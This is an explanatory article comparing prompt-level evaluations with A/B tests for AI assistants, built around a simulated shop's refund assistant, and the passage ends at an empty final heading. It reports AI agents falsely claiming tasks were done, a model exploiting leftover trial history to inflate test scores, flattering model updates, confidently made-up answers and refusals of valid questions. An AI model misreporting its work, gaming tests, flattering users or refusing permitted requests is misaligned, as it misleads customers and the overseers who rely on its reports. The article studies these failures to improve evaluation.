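# How generative AI products are evaluated before launch, and how this differs from A/B testing

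## What is being tested, and what are the two kinds of test?

A generative AI product is software that uses a large trained model to write text, make images or carry out tasks at a user's request. Its developers change it constantly, and nobody can tell from reading a change whether it will make the answers better or worse. So they test each new version, the candidate, in two ways. In a prompt-level test, which the industry calls an "eval" or "offline evaluation", they run the candidate on prompts or conversations they choose and grade the output, without any live users. In an A/B test, they give the candidate to a random share of real users, leave the rest on the current version, and compare the results for the two groups.

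For example, an online kitchenware shop might have an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about their orders and can issue refunds.

### The assistant and its parts

The assistant has four parts, and a candidate can change any of them. One is the language model, which extends a given text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Another is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop puts before every conversation and the customer never sees. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces one for a simulated shop. The assistant must find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before it changes anything in the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes.

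The tools are functions that the model calls by writing a request, which ordinary software around the model then executes. The simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) has seven: fetch the customer's record, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund, hand the case to a person, and reply. The interface is what the customer sees and uses, such as the chat window and its buttons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" (a model that uses tools over several steps) always tests the model and the surrounding software together.

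The same message from a customer can lead this assistant to do different things on different occasions. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Lowering the temperature setting $T$ concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a refund assistant with four possible next steps, each treated as a single token. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so about one in five customers with the same request is passed to a person. At temperature 0.5, the share falls to about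 one in eleven. Each drawn token is also added to the text from which the model computes the next scores, so a small early difference can grow into a different conversation.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the top token, but on ordinary servers the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that one model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because servers process many people's requests in one batch, the batch size changes with traffic, and the arithmetic rounds slightly differently at each batch size. With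 routines that do the arithmetic the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

Much of this variation is harmless. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish differences in wording, which may not matter for the task, from differences in action, which may. Two replies about a refund can share no sentence and both be right, and sometimes the right answer is one that nobody on the team thought of. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Testers therefore have to write down conditions that any good answer would meet, rather than simply compare the output with a stored answer, as they could for a pocket calculator.

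### One refund in a prompt-level test

Suppose the shop's current system prompt has the assistant start by asking why a customer wants a refund. The candidate prompt drops that question and has the assistant look up the order immediately and propose the refund. The team hopes fewer customers will give up halfway.

A test case is one prompt, conversation or task with its conditions for success. For example, a customer bought a $60 kettle nine days ago, opened the box, and now wants a refund. The shop's policy allows this with a 10% restocking fee, so the right refund is $54. The test case contains a small database with this order, instructions for whoever plays the customer (usually a second language model), and the conditions for success: there is one refund of $54 on this order, the database is otherwise unchanged, and the customer knows the amount. A test suite is a set of cases that the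 team runs and reports together.

Each run of the candidate on a test case is a trial. The assistant's output varies between trials, so one trial per case is weak evidence of how well it performs. Every trial should begin from a fresh copy of the database. Anthropic found that Claude did better than it should have on some internal tests because it could read the file history left by earlier trials.

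A trial is graded on its transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and on its final state, which is what the database contains at the end. A grader is the program, person or model that scores them, and a model used this way is called a judge model. Anthropic outlines a refund test that combines graders. One program checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks the transcript for identity verification, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation, and a conversation longer than ten turns fails. A judge model then applies a rubric, a list of written criteria, to assess whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

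In one trial of the kettle case, the candidate passes: it looks up the order, reads the policy, offers $54, gets the customer's agreement, issues the refund and confirms it. In another, it looks up the order, then skips the policy and the offer and refunds the full $60. This trial fails, even though the customer is delighted. The team also runs the current version on the same cases and compares the pass rates.

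### "Refunded" and a refund

In the worst trial for the kettle's owner, the assistant would write that $54 is on its way without ever calling the refund tool, and the conversation would read just like the good one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and counted it in 9,876 simulated service conversations by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. The task failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures the agent's closing message said the task was done. The retail tasks alone had 895 failures in 4,029 conversations, and 47% of those failures were false successes, so about one in ten simulated shoppers was wrongly told the task was done. *τ-Voice* (2026) describes a spoken case in which the agent changed the address on a customer's profile and claimed to have changed it on the orders too, but had made only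 one of the four changes the task required.

This is why the final state matters so much. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) made it the main criterion in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A trial scores 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed; otherwise it scores 0. The agent is free to choose its wording and look up whatever it likes. The method works only if each task has exactly one correct end state, so they ran every retail task more than 40 times and rewrote instructions that allowed more than one. However, *J-tau* (2026) notes that even after later revisions, the benchmark contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a unique correct result.

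An assistant can also handle a conversation badly and still leave the database correct. The refund tool in Mohammadi's simulated desk pays out whether or not anyone has checked eligibility, as a real payment system would. If the order is eligible, an assistant that skips the check therefore produces the same reply and refund as one that makes it, but the next customer may not be eligible. Other passes can be luck. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes an airline agent that passed because the simulated customer approved a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message. The test required an unchanged database, and the agent would have changed it given another turn. According to Advani, the paper found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes it examined.

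So the transcript needs grading as well, though how strictly is a matter of judgement. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid solutions that the test's designers did not foresee. It probably makes sense to require the steps that the shop's policy demands, such as checking the customer's identity and getting their confirmation, but not steps that are just the usual way to complete the task.

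### The same change in an A/B test

If the candidate passes, the shop can try it on customers. Software randomly assigns each customer to the candidate or to the control, which is the current version with its opening question. Each customer gets the same version on every visit. Both versions run over the same days, so that a sale or a postal strike affects both groups alike.

Random assignment lets the shop attribute a difference between the groups to the candidate. If customers chose their own version, the groups would differ before the test began. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 textbook on online experiments by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365 of how such differences can mislead. Subscribers who saw more crashes and error messages cancelled less often, because heavy users encounter more crashes and are also less likely to leave.

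Next the shop needs an online metric, a quantity it can measure on live users. It might take the share of customers who do not write in again about the same order within seven days. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, define the treatment effect as the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$E(B) = \bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A$$

Here $B$ is the candidate and $A$ is the control. Suppose each group has 20,000 customers, and 71.5% of the candidate's customers do not write again, compared with 70.0% of the control's. The estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points. A different 40,000 customers would have given a slightly different figure, so the shop also reports a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.4 points. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval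 excludes zero, so the shop has fair evidence that the candidate helps.

An overgenerous assistant would push the target metric up, because customers who got $60 back instead of $54 have no reason to write again. So the shop also watches guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the target improves. Money refunded per customer would be an obvious choice. The false "refunded" message should show up in the target metric itself, once customers check their bank accounts and write back angry.

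Kohavi and Longbotham recommend running an A/B test for at least one full week, to cover the weekly cycle, and preferably for several. The shop also waits seven days after the last customer's conversation, so its result will take at least two weeks.

### Where the two tests came from

A/B tests descend from the controlled trial. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, trace them to the same early twentieth-century statistics that produced randomised trials in medicine. Trials can fail when assignment isn't random. *Introduction and Motivation* describes an American trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that failed because physicians influenced the selection of patients, while British trials with blind protocols succeeded. Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000 to find the best number of search results per page, according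 to The Conversation's *A/B testing*. By 2020 Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 experiments a year, and about two thirds of the ideas they tested failed to improve the metric they targeted.

Prompt-level tests come from software engineering, where a programmer gives a piece of code a known input and checks the output. Benchmarks for language models adopted this method, and some run actual software tests. SWE-bench Verified gives models real programming problems and runs the project's own tests on the model's code. A solution has to fix the failing tests without breaking the others. Early benchmarks for agents mostly provided all the information at the start. Yao and colleagues added a policy the agent must obey and a simulated customer who reveals information gradually, much as in the kettle case. A product team's own test suite takes the form of a benchmark but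 has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether this assistant, with this prompt and these tools, got better or worse since last week.

### The two tests side by side

| | Prompt-level test | A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| What the team samples | Prompts and conversations it chose or wrote | Users, as they arrive |
| What it measures | The answer, the actions and the final state | What users do afterwards, on average |
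| What it must define first | A good result for each test case | A metric that stands for a good result overall |
| When it reports | Before release, as often as every change | After days or weeks of use |
| Who meets a fault | A simulated customer | A real one |

Most of the practical difference follows from the first row. A pass rate depends on how many cases of each kind the team put in the suite. If a fifth of the shop's test cases involve restocking fees but only one customer in fifty ever encounters one, the pass rate will not match the share of customers whom the assistant serves well. An A/B test gets the proportions right automatically but is unlikely to detect rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in a thousand would reach about 20 of the candidate's 20,000 customers and could move the average by at most 0.1 points, while the test's margin of error is 0.9 points either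 way. If somebody has thought of that fault, the team can write a test case for it and run it fifty times before anyone is harmed.

Teams with enough users tend to run the two kinds of test in sequence. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters out false alarms from software that scans code for leaked passwords and keys. The engineers reran their prompt-level tests after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, and recorded the version of each so they could trace each result to the change that caused it. On their test data, they eventually cut false alarms by 95% while keeping missed leaks within a preset limit. They took this as enough reason to start an online experiment, but not as proof of how the system would behave once developers were using it.

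## What can an A/B test show about a generative AI product, and what does it miss?

A prompt-level test of the shop's assistant covers only the simulated conversation. It can show that the assistant refunded $54 and told the customer, but not whether real customers will then write in again, keep shopping or stop buying from the shop. An A/B test measures that effect directly, even if nobody on the team understands why customers react that way.

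Each customer has two possible outcomes: $Y(1)$ if they get the candidate and $Y(0)$ if they get the current version. The candidate's effect on that customer is the difference between the two, which nobody can observe, because the customer only gets one version. Random assignment solves this for the average. The customers who get the candidate are a fair sample of all customers, so their average outcome estimates what would happen if everyone had the candidate. The control group does the same for the current version, and the difference between the groups estimates the treatment effect:

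$$\tau = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

Random assignment does not depend on a customer's patience, income or any other trait, so the team does not need to list or measure those traits.

Simulating the customers in both groups with language models would be quicker. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) work out when this could give the right answer. They show that it would if simulated customers had the same distribution of outcomes as real ones, but they consider that unrealistic. A less demanding option is to calibrate the simulated outcomes against human ones. This requires that the simulated outcome capture everything about the candidate that affects people, and that its relation to human behaviour also hold in the new test. They conclude that an A/B test on simulated users is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest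 to justify where simulation would help the most.

Ordinary A/B testing works on products built on language models once they have real users. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a property-search assistant in which a language model reorders the listings before the user sees them. From April 7 to May 8, 2026, half the users saw the model's order and half saw the old one. The model's order raised the click rate by 5.3% in relative terms and the number of visits users scheduled through the assistant by 4.8%.

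### What has to hold

Each version has to stay the same for the whole test. If the shop edits the candidate's prompt on day five, the result is an average over two candidates. The same can happen if the shop rents its model from another company and that company updates it during the test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that mostly ran for 7 to 14 days, in which the engineers held everything constant except the change they were testing.

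An A/B test also requires that one customer's version not affect another customer's outcome. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a new version that crashes a shared machine. The crash affects control users too, so the difference between the groups may not change. The shop has a similar problem if the candidate passes more cases to human staff. Customers on the current version wait longer in the shared queue, which makes the control look worse than it is. A separate queue for each group would fix this. Where users affect each other directly, as on a social network, experimenters can assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version.

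The team should choose the metric that decides the test before it sees the results. If it checks 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% significance level and the candidate affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend basing the decision on one criterion the organisation has agreed on, while still computing hundreds of metrics because they can turn up surprises.

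Checking the results every morning causes the same problem. The usual test relies on a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the candidate has no effect. If a team stops the first time the p-value drops below 0.05, each daily check adds another chance of a false positive. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) calculate in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false-positive rate within 10,000 observations. If the test can run indefinitely, a "significant" result is certain to appear eventually, even if the two versions are identical.

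Sequential testing makes it safe to look. Johari and colleagues define a p-value that stays valid under any rule $T$ for when to stop:

$$P(p_T \le s) \le s \quad \text{for all } s \in [0,1]$$

when there is no effect. To construct one, the software keeps a running ratio of how well the data fit "some effect", averaged over a range of plausible sizes, to how well they fit "no effect". If there is no effect, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the test runs, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look as often as it likes and stop when the ratio hits 20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tried both approaches on simulated survey data with no true effect, checking after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while the sequential method stayed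 below 5%.

*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service at Adobe that works this way. A sequential test has somewhat less statistical power than an ordinary test, provided the team running the ordinary test waits for a sample size it fixed in advance. A sequential test also protects only against chance. If the shop stops on a Wednesday because the ratio reached 20, it still has no data on weekend customers.

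### How many customers it takes

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the usual rule for sample size. Let each group have $n$ customers and let the outcome have variance $\sigma^2$. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect $d$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$ gives $15.68\,\sigma^2/d^2$, and they round the 15.68 up to 16. An outcome that is either yes or no has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yeses, so

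$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the current assistant resolves 70% of problems, the shop needs $16 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / 0.01^2 = 33{,}600$ customers in each group to detect a change of one percentage point. Detecting a half-point change takes four times as many, 134,400. With 20,000 customers per group, the test in the earlier example had 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 points or more.

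Teams running large products often look for much smaller effects than that. *PageLLM* (2025) describes a test on a shopping site where a language model arranged the search results page. The test ran for more than a week on over 10 million users. The value of goods sold rose by 0.44% and the click rate by 0.14%.

A test that is too small can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones it detects. Suppose the candidate's true effect is half a point and the shop has 20,000 customers per group. The power is then about 19%. A positive result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.9 points, so any significant positive result overstates the effect by 80% or more. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Low power also means that more of the apparent successes are flukes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that in a company where one idea in ten works, 22% of significant improvements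 are false at 80% power, and 53% at 20% power. They cite a published test in which 3 of 82 visitors converted in one group and 12 of 75 in the other, which was reported as a 337% improvement. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors in each group.

One way to need fewer customers is to leave out those whom the change could not have affected. If only one in ten of the shop's customers asks for a refund, the overall average dilutes the effect of a change to the refund procedure tenfold, and a test on everyone takes about ten times as much traffic as a test on the refund requests alone. The filter has to depend on what the customer did before the versions diverged, such as asking for a refund. If the shop instead counts customers to whom the assistant *offered* a refund, and the candidate offers more of them, the shop is comparing two different kinds of customer.

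CUPED, a method that Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, developed at Microsoft, removes differences between users that were already there before the test. If $X$ is a user's figure for some metric in the weeks before the test and $Y$ is the figure during it, the analysis replaces $Y$ with

$$Y' = Y - \theta(X - \bar{X}), \qquad \theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

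The correction lowers the result for a user who was always very active and raises it for a less active one. The candidate cannot have influenced $X$, and random assignment makes $X$ the same in both groups on average, so the correction does not bias the estimated effect. It multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. On the search engine Bing, it cut variance by about half, as much as doubling the number of users would.

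A coding assistant that people use daily might see similar gains, but the kitchenware shop probably would not. Most of its customers have asked for at most one refund before, which is too little history to predict well how the next one will go. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the number of customers needed would fall only from 33,600 to about 30,600.

### Customers who go missing

Before it looks at any outcome, the shop should check that the two groups are the sizes it planned. If it assigned customers evenly but finds 20,000 in one group and 19,200 in the other, the test has a fault called a sample ratio mismatch. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 19,000 tests, although the same ratio with 100 and 96 customers could easily arise by chance. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's A/B tests have a mismatch, and its software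 withholds the results of any test whose p-value for the group sizes is below 0.0005.

Users who are missing from a test's data are rarely typical. When a team at the news site MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall. Some people had clicked through the longer display so much that a filter classified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team fixed this, the result reversed. A test of a chat assistant could easily have the opposite problem. If the candidate's longest conversations time out before the software records them, the data will omit the customers with the hardest problems, and the candidate will look better than it is.

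### Rare faults in an average

Now suppose the candidate has a fault that occurs in 0.5% of conversations, and that satisfaction in those conversations drops from 80% to 40%. Overall satisfaction falls by $0.005 \times 40 = 0.2$ points. By the same rule as before, the shop needs

$$n = \frac{16 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.002^2} = 640{,}000$$

conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing. They also have to be independent. Ten conversations with the same annoyed customer contain less information than ten with different customers, and an analysis that ignores this will report too narrow a confidence interval.

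Most of this difficulty comes from the metric rather than the A/B test. If the team knows what the fault looks like, it can search both groups' transcripts and count the cases. The test then needs only about 1,600 conversations per group to detect a fault that occurs in 0.5% of the candidate's conversations and never in the control's. If the grader also falsely flags 2% of sound conversations, the number rises to about 14,600, still far fewer than 640,000. But someone has to think of the fault first, and the worst faults tend to be unanticipated.

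### Random and open-ended answers

A/B tests work on generative AI even though the same question can get a different answer each time. The candidate is a version of the assistant, including whatever randomness it has, and the treatment effect is the average effect of giving people that version. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer's problem is solved, random answers do not change the required sample size, because the variance $p(1-p)$ already covers every reason that outcomes differ, including the randomness in the answers. For other metrics, such as the length of a conversation, random answers can add some variance, so the test may need more users.

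Open-ended behaviour is a more serious complication, although it does not violate an assumption either. Unlike a new button, which affects the people who see it, a new system prompt can change any conversation on any subject. The A/B test still averages correctly over all these conversations, but it is much less useful for explaining the result. Anthropic lists this as a weakness of A/B tests, which give little indication of why a metric moved unless someone reads the transcripts thoroughly.

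The candidate may also have improved answers about refunds and worsened answers about delivery. The shop can check each topic separately if it sorts conversations by the customer's first message, but the samples are smaller. A topic that 5% of customers ask about leaves 1,680 of the 33,600 customers in each group, enough to detect only effects of about 4.5 points or larger. Checking many topics also brings back the problem of testing twenty things at once.

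### Answers that customers like and shouldn't

An A/B test can favour a less accurate assistant if its metric does not measure accuracy. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant whether the base of a kettle can go in the dishwasher. The assistant wrongly says yes, the customer thanks it and does not write again, and the shop's metric counts the problem as resolved. A candidate that makes up confident answers could therefore beat a control that admits when it does not know, even with perfect randomisation and a million customers. More data would make the estimated resolution rate more precise but would not show whether the answers were correct.

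Generative AI differs most from ordinary software in that users often can't judge whether it worked. Somebody who uses a checkout page can generally tell, but people often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer. Usage metrics could already mislead before generative AI. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that making a search engine worse forces people to enter more queries before they find what they want, so its market share can rise for a while. They prefer to measure repeat visits, but even these can be ambiguous for an assistant. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Meta to predict whether a user of the company's assistant would start a new session within six hours. Someone might do that because the last answer was good, or because it was bad and they need another one.

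Users may like an answer that doesn't benefit them, even when they are able to judge it. A student with homework due may prefer a finished essay to an explanation, and most people enjoy having their plans praised. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, although people in the A/B test had seemed to like it.

The shop can keep the random assignment but use a better measure, such as the share of goods that customers return. It could also have experts judge whether the answers were right in random transcripts from both groups, without telling them which version wrote which. The difference in error rates would be a treatment effect on real customers' questions, and it would not depend on whether customers noticed the errors. The experts would have to read about 3,300 conversations per group to tell a 10% error rate from an 8% one, which is enough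 work that the shop might consider a judge model.

### Effects that change with time

People may use a new assistant more because it is new, or do worse with it at first because they learned to phrase things for the old one. Random assignment does not remove these effects, but a control group can keep a team from blaming its latest change for a decline that would have happened anyway. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a randomised trial of nutrition chatbots, people in every group sent fewer messages over time. Having a language model rephrase the chatbot's template answers made no significant difference to how often people used it.

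A real difference may take a while to appear. *MATRI* (2026) compares two versions of a maternal-health assistant, one of which answered using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. The share of people who started using each version differed only modestly, but those with the retrieval version sent more messages and came back more often over follow-up periods of 7 to 30 days. Active users sent an average of 5.3 substantive messages with the retrieval version and 3.6 with the other. An average over everyone assigned to each version would be a safer comparison, because people become active users after the random assignment, and whether they do may depend on the version.

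Some effects take months to appear, so a short A/B test can miss them. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied how Google search users learn to ignore or notice ads, depending on the quality of the ads they have seen. Showing more ads can look profitable in a short test but lose money later, as users stop clicking. Google responded by halving the number of ads in its mobile search.

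A longer test alone would not have isolated what users learned, because the immediate effect of showing more ads also drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the two by giving both groups the same version after a treatment that usually lasted about three months. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned during the treatment. To track this learning as it happened, they also gave the new version to a freshly drawn group each day, whose members had the old version on nearly all other days. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before.

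The shop could use the same design to find out whether customers gradually stop checking what the assistant tells them, but it may want to replace the model before the three months are up. Large platforms can also keep a holdout group that gets none of the recent changes. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes how companies such as Facebook use one to measure the cumulative effect of many experiments. A holdout group shows whether a year of small gains produced an overall improvement, but not which change was responsible, and somebody has to keep the old version running.

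### More candidates than customers

A developer can write twenty system prompts in an afternoon. Testing all of them against the control, with 33,600 customers per group, takes 705,600 customers. With twenty comparisons, at least one is also likely to look significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by twenty, which raises the requirement to about 63,000 customers per group, or 1.3 million in all. The A/B test's assumptions still hold, but it needs too many customers to be a practical way to search for good ideas.

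Even very large companies can't A/B test every change they consider. Li and colleagues say that each result on Meta's assistant takes seven days and that a typical experiment settles only a few of the comparisons teams would like to make. Website teams get around this limit by running many tests on the same users at once, which works if one test changes the search box and another changes the checkout page. But two new system prompts affect the same conversations, so tests of them have to split the traffic. Teams therefore use prompt-level tests to choose which candidates to A/B test.

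### Harm while the test runs

By the time the shop has collected its 640,000 conversations with the candidate, the fault will have affected about 3,200 of them, or 0.5%. A sequential test on a guardrail metric can stop the experiment early if the damage is large enough to detect, but it can't undo the harm already done.

The usual precaution is to begin with a small share of customers and increase it in steps. This catches common failures but often misses rare ones. A fault that affects one in a hundred customers is almost certain to occur among the first 500, while a fault that affects one in a thousand has about a 39% chance. Even when a fault occurs, someone has to notice it. The team should not simply pool the results from the different steps. If the candidate goes to 1% of customers on Friday and 50% on Saturday, nearly all of its customers are Saturday shoppers, while the control has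 a mixture from both days, so the comparison is unfair.

Kohavi and Longbotham's rule is that an organisation may test a change on some users if its own standards would allow it to release the change to everyone without an experiment. This makes good sense for a new page layout, but it depends heavily on those standards when the change is an assistant that can issue refunds and answer questions about hot appliances. The shop needs reasonable evidence that the candidate is safe before any customer uses it, and an A/B test cannot provide that.

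## How are conversations tested before users see a new version?

The shop has to get that evidence from conversations without real customers. Its usefulness depends on which conversations the team puts in its test suite, who plays the customer, and whether a pass means that the assistant did its job.

### Where the test cases come from

In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic suggests that developers start with the checks they already do by hand before a release. They can then turn failures reported in the bug tracker and support queue into test cases, beginning with those that affect users most. Twenty to fifty simple cases from real failures are a good start, because early changes to an assistant tend to have effects large enough to see in a small suite. Later improvements are smaller, so the suite has to become larger and harder to detect them.

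Support tickets only cover failures that customers noticed and reported, so somebody has to read logged conversations to find the rest. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide for engineers and product managers, recommends reading about 100 varied ones. Someone who knows the product reads at least the first 30 without a model's help, because a model's early guesses can bias the reader, and writes down anything that went wrong. A model can then search the remaining conversations for similar problems, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reader also sorts the problems into kinds and continues until new conversations stop revealing new kinds. The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when an assistant says an order has shipped but has no tool for fetching the tracking link.

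In a random sample of 100 conversations, a fault that affects 3% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 0.1% has only about a 10% chance.

A product that hasn't launched has no logs to read. Girme, Miller and colleagues write in *Eval-driven development* that Airbnb's teams instead run 100 inputs through a prototype, inventing them if necessary, and read every output. In their simplified example, an assistant answers questions about a travel platform's support policies. Fifteen of the 100 answers contain policy details that are not in the source documents, eight are correct but too long, five refuse valid questions, and three have a broken format. The team then builds tests for these failures.

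In *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) describe how they tested Dropbox Dash, an assistant that searches a company's files. They used public question sets, the most common questions from Dropbox's own staff, and questions that a language model wrote from widely shared documents. When they began scoring samples of live traffic, they found failures that the synthetic questions had often missed. For example, the assistant couldn't find material in rare file formats, and it made things up when a question was vague. They added these failures to their test data.

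### Making a pass mean something

Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose a case says only that a customer wants to return an opened kettle and that the assistant should handle this properly. One expert might expect a $54 refund, while another might expect the assistant to suggest an exchange first. Someone has to decide which is right and write that into the case, or the pass rate will partly depend on who did the grading.

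The task instructions also have to include everything the grader checks. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks. If a task requires a script but the instructions don't specify where to save it, and the grader looks in only one folder, a good script can fail.

A reference solution, a known answer that should pass every grader, can expose such mistakes. For the kettle, the team could write a conversation that handles the $54 refund correctly. If the graders fail it, the fault is in the graders or the case. It also makes sense to run the graders on a known bad answer, such as the $60 refund, because a grader that passes everything would pass the reference solution too.

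These faults can be large. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research by running its code, and Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading had marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others had random results that couldn't be matched exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its steps), the same model scored 95%. Anthropic gives only the combined effect, so much of the gain may have come from the new scaffold. A team that trusted the first score might have rejected a model that could do nearly all of the tasks.

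A faulty grader can make the comparison unfair by harming either the candidate or the current version more than the other. Anthropic describes an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some of METR's tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction failed, and did worse than models that ignored it. If a capable model fails a test case in every one of many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the test case first.

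### Cases where the assistant should hold back

If every refund case in the suite involves an eligible order, an assistant that gives everyone a refund will pass them all. Anthropic faced the same problem when it tested web search in its chat application, Claude.ai. A suite containing only questions that require a search would favour a model that searches for almost everything. So the team included questions that call for a search, such as what the weather is, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A change that reduced unnecessary searches could easily make the model skip necessary ones, or the reverse, and the team revised both the prompt and the suite many times before it found a good balance.

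The shop's tests could include a customer whose return period ended last week, one who asks how refunds work but doesn't want one, and one who asks for a refund on somebody else's order. Kulkarni and colleagues similarly include questions that have no answer in the files. The team should report separate pass rates for cases that should end in a refund and cases that shouldn't. Otherwise, the overall score could stay the same when a candidate issues more correct refunds but also more incorrect ones.

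### Running the suite and reading the transcripts

Even when each trial starts with a fresh database, trials can affect each other if they share a machine. If twenty trials run on a server that runs out of memory, they may all fail for a reason unrelated to the assistant. The candidate should also run with the same prompt, tools and settings that customers would get.

Whenever an engineer at Dropbox proposes a change, software tests the assistant on about 150 core questions and returns the results within ten minutes. If the scores fall below a preset limit, the engineer can't merge the change. These questions form a regression suite, which checks that the product still does what it already did well. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many drops in quality came from edits to prompts rather than from new models. Changing a single word in an instruction could make the assistant's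 citations much less accurate.

Anthropic does not take the scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. The transcript of a failed trial shows whether the assistant made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid answer. The team should read some of the passes too, since an assistant can pass by luck.

### Replaying a logged conversation

The kettle case takes several turns, so the test needs a source of customer messages. One option is to replay a real conversation. The software copies the log up to and including one of the customer's messages, and the candidate version writes the next reply. The customer's wording is real, including any spelling mistakes, and the team can run both versions fifty times each from the same point.

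The logged customer can't react to the new reply. In the shop's logs, the assistant asks why the customer wants a refund, and the customer answers that the lid doesn't fit. The new version looks up the order and offers a $54 refund without asking why. If the software replays the customer's next logged message anyway, the customer explains the problem with the lid and doesn't respond to the offer. The new version can't properly issue the refund, because the customer hasn't agreed to it.

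If the test starts later in the conversation, the assistant's earlier messages come from the old version, so the candidate has to continue a conversation it might never have got into. The logs also contain no later turns for customers who gave up at the opening question, whom the candidate is supposed to help. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks that use pre-written user messages in general for producing unnatural and shallow conversations.

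Replay is still a good way to test a single decision, such as whether the assistant checks the policy before it answers a question about fees. The team has to remove personal details from the logs and restore the database to its state on the day of the conversation. If the database isn't restored, an order that was nine days old in the conversation may be too old for a refund when the test runs.

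### Letting a model play the customer

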